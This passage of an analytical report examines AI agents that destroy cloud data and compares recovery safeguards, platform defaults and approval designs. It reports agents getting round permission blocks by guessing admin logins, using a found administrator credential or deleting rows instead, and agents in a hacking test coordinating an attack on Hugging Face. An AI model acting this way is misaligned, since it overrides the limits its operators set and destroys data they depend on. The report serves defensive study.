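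The classes are more useful as questions to ask about an action than as ready-made answers. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 tools, and all of the labels are still drafts. Only Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample, giving 148 ratings, 139 of them by approving AI suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were stricter. Sufi agreed with the draft label for just one of the 31 tools it classed as restorable. The recovery experiments used small, artificial examples on local machines, not cloud services.

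### When the agent destroys the means of recovery

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 public incidents into 12 types of failure, some of which overlap. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. The agent was acting largely on its own in 20 of those.

In one incident, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a single project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, which is a form of soft delete, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

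Wang, Zhu and colleagues also cite the PocketOS case, although Railway's separate copy survived. They classify it mainly as an incident where nobody had time to intervene. Of the 60 incidents of that type, 54 involved agents acting largely on their own.

Some losses affect people who have no connection with the agent. An agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. A backup of the list might have shown the old order, but putting the person back could be unfair to anyone who had since moved up.

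These cases come from two public databases of AI incidents, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

Kaya and colleagues provide experimental evidence that agents sometimes destroy backups because a backup can look like clutter. Their test database had a copy of the orders table beside the original. With default settings, small models caused permanent loss in 392 trials, and in 215 of those they destroyed only the copy. Most of these losses came from a request to remove everything except a list of named tables. The rest came from a request to free disk space, for which the copy was an obvious thing to delete.

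The first request practically told the agent to delete the copy, so the figures overstate how often an agent would delete it by chance. But companies do ask for such cleanups, and the person asking may not remember which table is the backup.

### Shared credentials and independent failures

Adding more safeguards helps much less if one credential can defeat them all. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

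Suppose an agent makes two destructive calls a year against a shop's database. Deletion protection misses 20% of them, soft delete misses 10%, and a backup misses 1%. If the three safeguards fail independently, the expected number of permanent losses is:

**2 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a year**

That is one loss every 2,500 years. Now suppose that in 5% of cases, the agent has a credential that defeats all three:

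**2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0002) = about 0.1 a year**

The shop should now expect a permanent loss every ten years, which is about 250 times as often. The table compares some ways to improve this:

| Change | Expected losses a year | About one loss every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1004 | 10 years |
| Add a fourth safeguard that misses 1%, but which the same credential defeats | 0.1000 | 10 years |
| Put deletion protection out of that credential's reach | 0.0204 | 49 years |
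| Put the backup out of that credential's reach | 0.0014 | 725 years |

The fourth safeguard makes almost no difference, because the shared credential causes nearly all the losses. Giving even the weakest of the three safeguards its own credential reduces losses by about 80%. The result doesn't depend much on the 5% figure, because ordinary misses would matter more only if the shared credential defeated every safeguard in fewer than about one case in 5,000.

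An organization with three safeguards under one administrator's credential should usually move one of them to a different credential before buying a fourth. In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, a single credential was enough to delete both the live data and the recent backups the customer was relying on.

Safeguards can also fail together when a deletion goes unnoticed for too long. After a year, the recovery window will have closed and most backups will have expired, even if separate credentials protect them. Longer retention and better monitoring help with this.

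### Agents that err and agents that persist

A safeguard's refusal can correct an agent's mistake, such as choosing the wrong database, if it makes the agent check its target. But other agents treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to finish the job.

Kaya and colleagues asked agents running on small models to remove an unused table, but gave them a database identity that wasn't allowed to do so. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent tried to log in under a name it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root". The databases refused every attempt. In a later run on MariaDB, an agent made four such guesses, then found an administrator's credential in a settings table and used it to drop the unused table. The agent described this openly in its report.

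Agents also switched to commands that they were allowed to use. In 14 of 72 PostgreSQL and MySQL trials of a task about freeing disk space, the database blocked agents from dropping or emptying a table, and they deleted rows from it instead. They were trying to complete the user's task, so an agent can keep working around a block without wanting to cause harm.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in supposedly isolated environments. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the investigations, some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that one of them had set up, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the attack. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached internal datasets and service credentials.

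That was a hacking test, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way. But it shows that a company can't always assume an agent will have only the credentials it was given. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of the incident with a rule against messaging other agents. Of the 50 agents that lacked a key they needed, 39 still posted on the message board.

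The safeguards differ in how much they rely on the agent's behaviour:

| What the protection relies on | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent stops when something tells it to | Written instructions, warnings, Terraform's prevent_destroy, and deletion protection that the agent's own credential can remove |
| The agent never obtains a stronger credential | Deletion protection that only another identity can remove, locks that an administrator can override, and unlocked copies in a recovery account |
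| Neither, until the retention period ends | Compliance-mode locks, permanent vault locks, and recovery windows that nobody can shorten |

A compliance-mode lock still works if an agent obtains an administrator's credential, because AWS doesn't let even the root user delete the locked data early. A company should have at least one safeguard of this type for data it can't do without. Even then, a persistent agent could take the live service down, stop new backups or lock the company out of its account.

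### Does good recovery encourage riskier use?

One objection is that people who trust their backups will give agents more access. Safety researchers call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when they feel better protected.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better recovery prevents 90% of permanent data losses, but users respond by giving agents so much more access that errors of every kind rise fivefold. Permanent data losses would still fall by half, but disclosures and mistaken payments would rise fivefold because recovery does nothing about them. The objection is therefore weak for deletions alone, but more serious for an agent that also handles money or private data.

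Little of the available evidence tests whether safeguards lead people to take more risks with agents, an effect known as risk compensation. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) examined when people used a chat assistant to manage records instead of doing the work themselves. Deletions drew an average of 0.386 chat interactions, compared with 0.250 for updates, although the researchers had expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations. Use depended more on the user than on the task. These results suggest that people don't adjust closely to risk, which would weaken risk compensation, but the study didn't vary how easily they could recover from a mistake.

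In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use an agent for five everyday tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Students consistently regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. This suggests that an undo feature may not satisfy people who want to approve an action first. But the students did not do the same task with and without an undo feature, so the study can't show whether undo makes people grant more access.

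There is better evidence that supervision can lapse when a system seems reliable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his final trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Driving differs from managing databases, and the driver was relying on Autopilot's good performance, not on a way to undo mistakes. Still, a company whose backups have rescued it several times might grow similarly careless.

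After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev improved his backups and also stopped letting agents run Terraform. But he was reacting to a frightening loss, and someone who had good backups from the start might not have restricted the agent's access.

Waghmare and Sufi's rules let an agent act without asking for approval if the action can be undone. When they replayed recorded sessions, saving copies of certain files before the agent acted on them removed 15 approval prompts. The copies could restore all 15 files, but 14 of the prompts were in sessions where an attacker had planted instructions. A person reviewing those sessions would have had fewer chances to notice that something was wrong.

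This doesn't show whether recovery features make people careless. In the meantime, companies can decide how much access to give an agent based on the errors that recovery wouldn't fix. A tested backup is a good reason to let an agent reorganise a database, but not to let it email customers or issue refunds.

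## Should cloud platforms change their defaults?

Default settings matter most when people create resources without thinking about deletion. The default with the strongest case is a short delay before a platform permanently destroys anything that holds data. Refusing deletions by default is harder to justify, because scripts that routinely remove test systems would have to switch the protection off.

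### What is on or off today

The table shows what a customer gets without choosing a setting.

| Safeguard | Through the API | In the web console |
|---|---|---|
| AWS databases (RDS): deletion protection | Off | On |
| AWS S3 storage: versioning | Off | Off |
| AWS S3 storage: Object Lock | Off | Off |
| Google Cloud SQL databases: deletion protection | Off | On |
| Google Cloud object storage: soft delete | On, 7 days | On, 7 days |
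| Azure Backup: soft delete | On, 14 days | On, 14 days |
| Railway volumes: delayed deletion | On, 48 hours | On, 48 hours |

AWS leaves deletion protection off by default when a database is created through an API call, according to its *CreateDBInstance* reference page. It also keeps automated backups for one day by default, though the caller can choose up to 35 days. In the web console, AWS turns deletion protection on by default. When AWS introduced the setting in 2018, the console did this only for customers who chose the "production" option, so the default seems to have become broader.

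The console also makes users type "delete me" before it deletes a database. By default, neither safeguard applies to programs that use the API. Agents tend to use the API, so they are more likely to create unprotected databases. The default varies by service, however, and AWS's *deletionProtection* lists protection as on by default for Neptune, its graph database service.

Google Cloud turns on deletion protection for SQL databases created in the console or with Terraform, but leaves it off for others. A clone inherits the original's setting, so an agent that clones an unprotected database creates a second unprotected one.

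New S3 buckets start without versioning, according to AWS's *Enabling versioning on buckets*. Object Lock is also optional. AWS once told customers to contact support to enable it on an existing bucket. They can now do this themselves, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enabling S3 Object Lock on existing buckets* (2023).

Terraform's defaults depend on the plug-in that connects it to each provider:

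| Resource created with Terraform | Deletion protection by default |
|---|---|
| AWS databases | Off |
| Google Cloud SQL databases | On |
| Most other Google Cloud resources | Off |
| Grafana Cloud stacks | On, since version 4.0.0 of the plug-in |

Sourcery's *AWS RDS Instance Deletion Protection Disabled* describes as high risk a Terraform file that omits the deletion protection setting for an AWS database. Datadog's *RDS DB instance with deletion protection disabled* rates the same omission in CloudFormation as low severity. Both companies sell tools that find such problems, so specialists disagree about how much the omission matters.

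Google Cloud's *Deletion policy* describes a setting on nearly all resources in its Terraform plug-in. The default, "DELETE", allows deletion, but the page advises the plug-in's developers to make "PREVENT" the default where accidental deletion would matter. Like prevent_destroy, the setting works only within Terraform.

### How Microsoft and Grafana changed their defaults

Microsoft calls its policy for Azure Backup "secure by default". Where the policy has fully launched, customers can't turn off soft delete with any version of the API. Microsoft keeps deleted backups free for the first 14 days and charges only after that. The policy also covers most backups that would otherwise be deleted when someone shortens their retention period, which an agent might do to save money.

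Microsoft is introducing the policy in stages and has fully launched it in five regions for one of Azure's two types of vault. In preview regions, version 2.75.0 of Azure's command-line tool prevents customers from turning soft delete off, but earlier versions still allow it. The gradual rollout gives customers time to update their scripts.

Since July 2025, Grafana Labs has by default protected customers' new stacks from deletion, though customers can opt out. Each stack contains a customer's monitoring tools. The default applies to stacks created on the company's website or with recent versions of Terraform, Crossplane or Ansible.

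Grafana Labs left existing stacks without deletion protection to avoid breaking customers' scripts. When a customer upgrades the Terraform plug-in, Terraform proposes adding the new version's default protection to any stack that lacks it. The customer can accept the change or set the protection to "false".

Microsoft can make soft delete compulsory because it only delays deletion by 14 days. Customers must always be able to turn off deletion protection, or they could never delete anything it protects.

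### The case for safer defaults

People tend to choose the easiest option, even when a safer one exists. The PocketOS token had too much access partly because that kind of token was the easiest to create.

Agents also often fail to use safe options that are available to them. Wang and colleagues tested models on rebuilt incidents, and some of the hardest included a safe way to finish the task, such as a command that ran tests on a temporary database. The models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions on these incidents. When the task named the safe option, they caused harm in 17% to 60%. An optional safeguard may therefore do little to prevent agent errors unless someone points it out to the agent, whereas a default applies even if no one does.

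Agents also bring in customers who know less about infrastructure. Abdelwahab says many people now reach Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the platform's designers expected. Someone who asks an agent to build an online shop may not know that the shop has a separate disk, let alone that the disk needs deletion protection.

A deletion may also harm a company's customers. The car rental firms that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion had chosen neither Railway nor the agent, and Crane points out that many were small businesses that had no idea such a failure was possible. PocketOS could have paid for better backups, but its customers had no way to check whether it had. Default safeguards on a platform give such customers some protection even if the company they rely on has overlooked the risk.

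When Google Cloud turned on soft delete for all existing and new storage buckets, it argued that accidental deletions were "all too common" and that much of the stored data was critical to businesses.

### Crane's five demands

After the deletion, Crane listed five things that vendors should provide before they encourage customers to connect agents to services that can destroy data. Railway's response meets some of them:

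| Crane's demand | What Railway's post describes |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself | A 48-hour delay instead of a confirmation |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Project tokens that customers can limit to one environment, and a promise to make the choice clearer |
| Backups stored separately from the original volume | Offsite disaster backups, which Railway already kept, and a new delay before customers' own backups disappear |
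| Published recovery commitments | No commitment on recovery time |
| Safeguards that don't depend on the agent's instructions | A delay that applies to all API callers |

The forms of confirmation Crane suggests offer different levels of protection. An agent can type a volume's name as easily as a person can. It can also approve an emailed request if it has access to the inbox. A text message to an engineer's phone is harder for an agent to intercept.

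The evidence most clearly supports the last demand. Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step from 208 sessions, changing one part of the agent's context at a time. In 42 cases, mostly from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent kept taking the step even when the preceding tool output warned of the hazard. For such agents, clearer instructions would probably help less than a platform that refuses or delays the call.

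Railway's principle is that "Destructive actions should have undo paths." Unlike Crane's first demand, this lets an agent make the mistake but gives people time to reverse it. Delaying permanent deletion doesn't interrupt routine work, but it doesn't prevent an outage either. The rental firms would still have lost access to their bookings until someone restored the volume.

### The case against

#### Scripts and test environments

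According to Abdelwahab, deployment scripts have long relied on Railway's API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. Delaying deletion could break a script that deletes a disk and then immediately creates another with the same name, or one that needs the freed storage space.

Providers can avoid some of these problems. Microsoft lets a customer create a new backup vault with the same name while the old one is in soft delete. AWS makes every caller wait at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, which is an even better precedent. Railway extended its delay on volume deletion to all API callers within days of the PocketOS deletion. Its posts don't include the number of scripts this affected.

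Deletion protection causes more trouble because it makes the delete call fail. Development teams often create a complete system, test it and remove it within an hour, so they have to turn the protection off. That setting can then spread as people copy old files. In one code change, the University of Cambridge noted that Google's Terraform plug-in protects Cloud Run services and jobs by default, and that the setting should be "false" for tests. HashiCorp also turns protection off in a published test of Google's databases. An agent that copied either example for a live system would leave that system unprotected.

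Error messages can encourage the same habit. In *How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced*, someone new to Terraform describes an error that appeared every time they applied a change. Terraform kept trying to replace their database, and deletion protection blocked it. The error message said to set the protection to "false" to proceed, but the user wanted to stop the error without deleting the database.

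The default had apparently saved this person's database, but the error message showed how to get around it, as AWS's does for protected servers. Delaying deletion avoids this problem because the delete call succeeds, leaving no error for a person or script to work around.

#### Storage costs

A delay means that someone has to pay to store deleted data. The extra amount depends on how much data the customer deletes:

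**extra data stored = data deleted each day × length of the delay in days**

Suppose a bucket always holds 1,000 gigabytes, because new files replace deleted ones. At an illustrative 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, it costs $23 a month without soft delete. A seven-day delay adds:

| Share of the data deleted each day | Extra data stored | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 GB | $1.61 |
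| 20% | 1,400 GB | $32.20 |
| 100% | 7,000 GB | $161 |

Delaying permanent deletion costs little for data that rarely changes but can multiply the storage bill for temporary files. Google Cloud recommends keeping these files in buckets without soft delete, and offers a tool that suggests where to turn it off.

Some companies have turned soft delete off more widely. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled it on all its existing managed Google Cloud buckets from 28 August 2024. Its backup system already kept data for seven days, and soft delete would have added seven more at its customers' expense. The timing suggests price mattered, since Google's free introductory period, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, ended three days later.

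Instaclustr's decision shows that customers may not want to pay for two delays. But the delays don't protect against exactly the same mistakes. If someone deleted the backup files directly through Google's API, Instaclustr's own retention schedule presumably wouldn't bring them back.

Versioning is a more expensive default because old versions don't expire automatically. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains that AWS charges for every version as a complete file. If a program overwrites a 10-gigabyte file every day, a year of old versions takes up about 3,650 gigabytes and costs about $84 a month at the same price. A default that keeps old versions for seven days would cost less than $2 a month.

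#### Duties to erase data

A deletion delay, like a permanent lock, can conflict with duties to erase personal data. EU law requires erasure without undue delay, and companies generally have a month to respond to a request. A deletion delay of 48 hours or 14 days fits within that month, but one of 90 days is harder to reconcile with the rule.

Google's object storage doesn't allow permanent deletion during the soft-delete period. This protects against mistaken deletions but forces a company to wait even when it has a good reason to erase the data sooner. Platforms could instead allow early permanent deletion with a second person's approval.

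#### Responsibility for access

Amazon's statement on the Cost Explorer outage, which Engadget published in full, suggests a more basic objection. If its argument about misconfigured access also applies to cloud customers, then whoever grants access should be responsible for limiting it, and a company that gives an agent an administrator's credential has chosen to take the risk.

Customers know their systems better than AWS does. AWS can't tell, for example, which of two databases a shop has stopped using, but it doesn't need to know this to keep a deleted database for a few days.

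After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second check even when someone has a role with too many permissions. A deletion delay would similarly protect customers from their own configuration mistakes.

### Would narrower credentials be enough?

Limiting credentials prevents some mistakes without delaying any legitimate deletion. Railway offers four kinds of access:

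| Access | What a mistaken call could affect |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in all of the user's workspaces |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth, for outside applications | Whatever the user has allowed the application to do |

Ji and colleagues draw on an access control model from NIST, the US standards agency, in which access depends on who is acting, what they want to do, which resource they want to use, and the environment. Railway's tokens don't limit the action. The limits by operation that Crane demands would fix this. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

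Railway also lets agents connect through a browser sign-in. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. This removes the need for a long-lived token on the user's computer. An agent that can also run terminal commands could still find and use another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

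A short-lived token also doesn't protect the resources it covers while it is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after an hour would have made no difference.

Agents can also choose excessive permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it.

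Narrow credentials work best when someone knows in advance which actions the agent will need. An agent that looks after test databases needs to delete some of them and may delete the wrong one. A project token and a deletion delay work well together here because the token limits the damage to one project and the delay gives someone time to recover the database.

### Confirmations and approval fatigue

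Confirmations prevented all harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but their simulated user was much more careful than real ones tend to be.

The 93% approval rate for permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. An experiment gives better evidence of how carefully people check.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

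Anthropic also tested an AI classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic used the study to support its decision to replace prompts with the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they might have taken more care with a database their business depended on. But the difference is large, and the decline during longer sessions fits with people getting tired of checking.

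Many users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

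Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has used the classifier by default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so fewer people will see individual commands before they reach a cloud provider. The classifier protects only sessions in Anthropic's products, whereas a provider's delay applies to every agent and script. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

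### Approval outside the agent's reach

A more reliable confirmation would have to come from the cloud provider and go to a person through a route that the agent can't use. It would need several features:

1. **The provider holds the request.** The agent can ask for a deletion, but the resource stays in place until someone approves it. If the agent's own software handles the approval, an agent can avoid the check by calling the API directly.
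2. **The approver uses a separate credential.** A physical security key or an app on a locked phone would work. A browser session on the agent's computer might not.
3. **The provider describes the consequences.** The approver sees the resource's name, when someone last used it, which services depend on it and whether a backup exists. The agent's explanation shouldn't be the only information, because the agent may have misunderstood the task. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason.
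4. **Approval covers one exact action.** If the agent changes the target, it has to ask again.
5. **Requests are rare.** The provider asks only about actions that would be hard to reverse.

Wang and colleagues' work supports the fourth feature. They rebuilt an incident in which a tool changed after a user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system stored only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked that the tool's description was unchanged. Similarly, approving the deletion of a specific database identifier, rather than of "old databases", would prevent an agent from choosing the wrong database.

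Making approval requests rare won't be enough by itself, since testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The form of the request may also matter. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, though it doesn't show that they notice danger more often, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A provider could present a deletion as a plan that states its purpose and effects.

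Someone also has to be available to approve deletions. If an agent finds a fault at 3 a.m., it may have to wait until morning to delete anything. The delay could be acceptable for a database but expensive if it keeps hundreds of idle servers running.

### Designs for a safer default

Platforms could combine several designs, since each has a different weakness:

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
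|---|---|---|
| Delay deletion only for resources that hold data | People can undo a mistake, while servers and networks can still disappear immediately | Doesn't prevent an outage or stop data calls |
| Exempt resources marked as temporary | Tests stay fast and cheap | An agent or a copied script could mark live data as temporary |
| Require a second identity for permanent deletion | Allows early erasure without letting the agent purge its own mistake | Small teams have to manage another credential |
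| Apply stricter rules to agents' credentials | Leaves people and established scripts unaffected | An agent can use a person's credential instead |
| Publish recovery commitments | Customers know what help to expect | Doesn't prevent any deletion |

The first three designs would work well as one default. In pseudocode, the rules could look like this:

```
DELETE a resource
    if it holds no data:             delete it now
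    if it is marked as temporary:    delete it now
    otherwise:                       hide it for 7 days
                                     and notify the owner

PURGE a hidden resource early
    if the caller deleted it:        refuse
    if a second person approves:     destroy it now
```

Suppose an agent deletes a shop's live database by mistake. The shop goes offline, but the owner gets a notification and can restore the database that day. If the agent tries to purge the database before the owner restores it, the provider refuses. If the agent deletes a web server that holds no data, the deletion is immediate, and the shop can rebuild the server from its infrastructure code.

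The cost would be low for most databases. If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte a month, for example, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte database for seven days costs about $2.33. A company that deletes 1,000 10-gigabyte test databases a month would pay about $233 a month. The provider could absorb this cost, as Microsoft does with deleted backups, or the company could mark its test databases as temporary.

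Platforms should allow the temporary mark only when someone creates the resource. Otherwise, an agent could mark a live database as temporary and then delete it. The exemption could also end after a week, so that a test database that has become important gets the normal delay. Google Cloud already lets companies use tags to turn soft delete off by default for new buckets, although this exemption doesn't expire.

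Stricter rules for agents would be a useful addition, but they shouldn't replace a deletion delay that applies to everyone. Railway could recognise agents that connect through its browser sign-in and refuse to let them purge anything. It couldn't easily recognise an agent that uses an engineer's token, because the agent's calls look the same as those from the engineer's script.

Platforms also have to decide whether to apply new defaults to existing resources. Google turned on soft delete for all its existing buckets, while Grafana left old stacks unprotected until customers accepted the change. Soft delete is easier to extend to old resources because scripts can still delete them. For deletion protection, Grafana's approach is less likely to break something, but customers who never update their tools remain unprotected.

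If providers don't change their defaults, they could at least publish what they will do after a mistaken deletion. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. A useful commitment would state which copies the provider keeps and for how long, whom to contact, and when the customer will get an answer. For example, a hosting company could promise to keep offsite copies for 14 days and to tell customers within two hours whether it can restore one. Customers could then decide before an emergency whether to pay for another backup.
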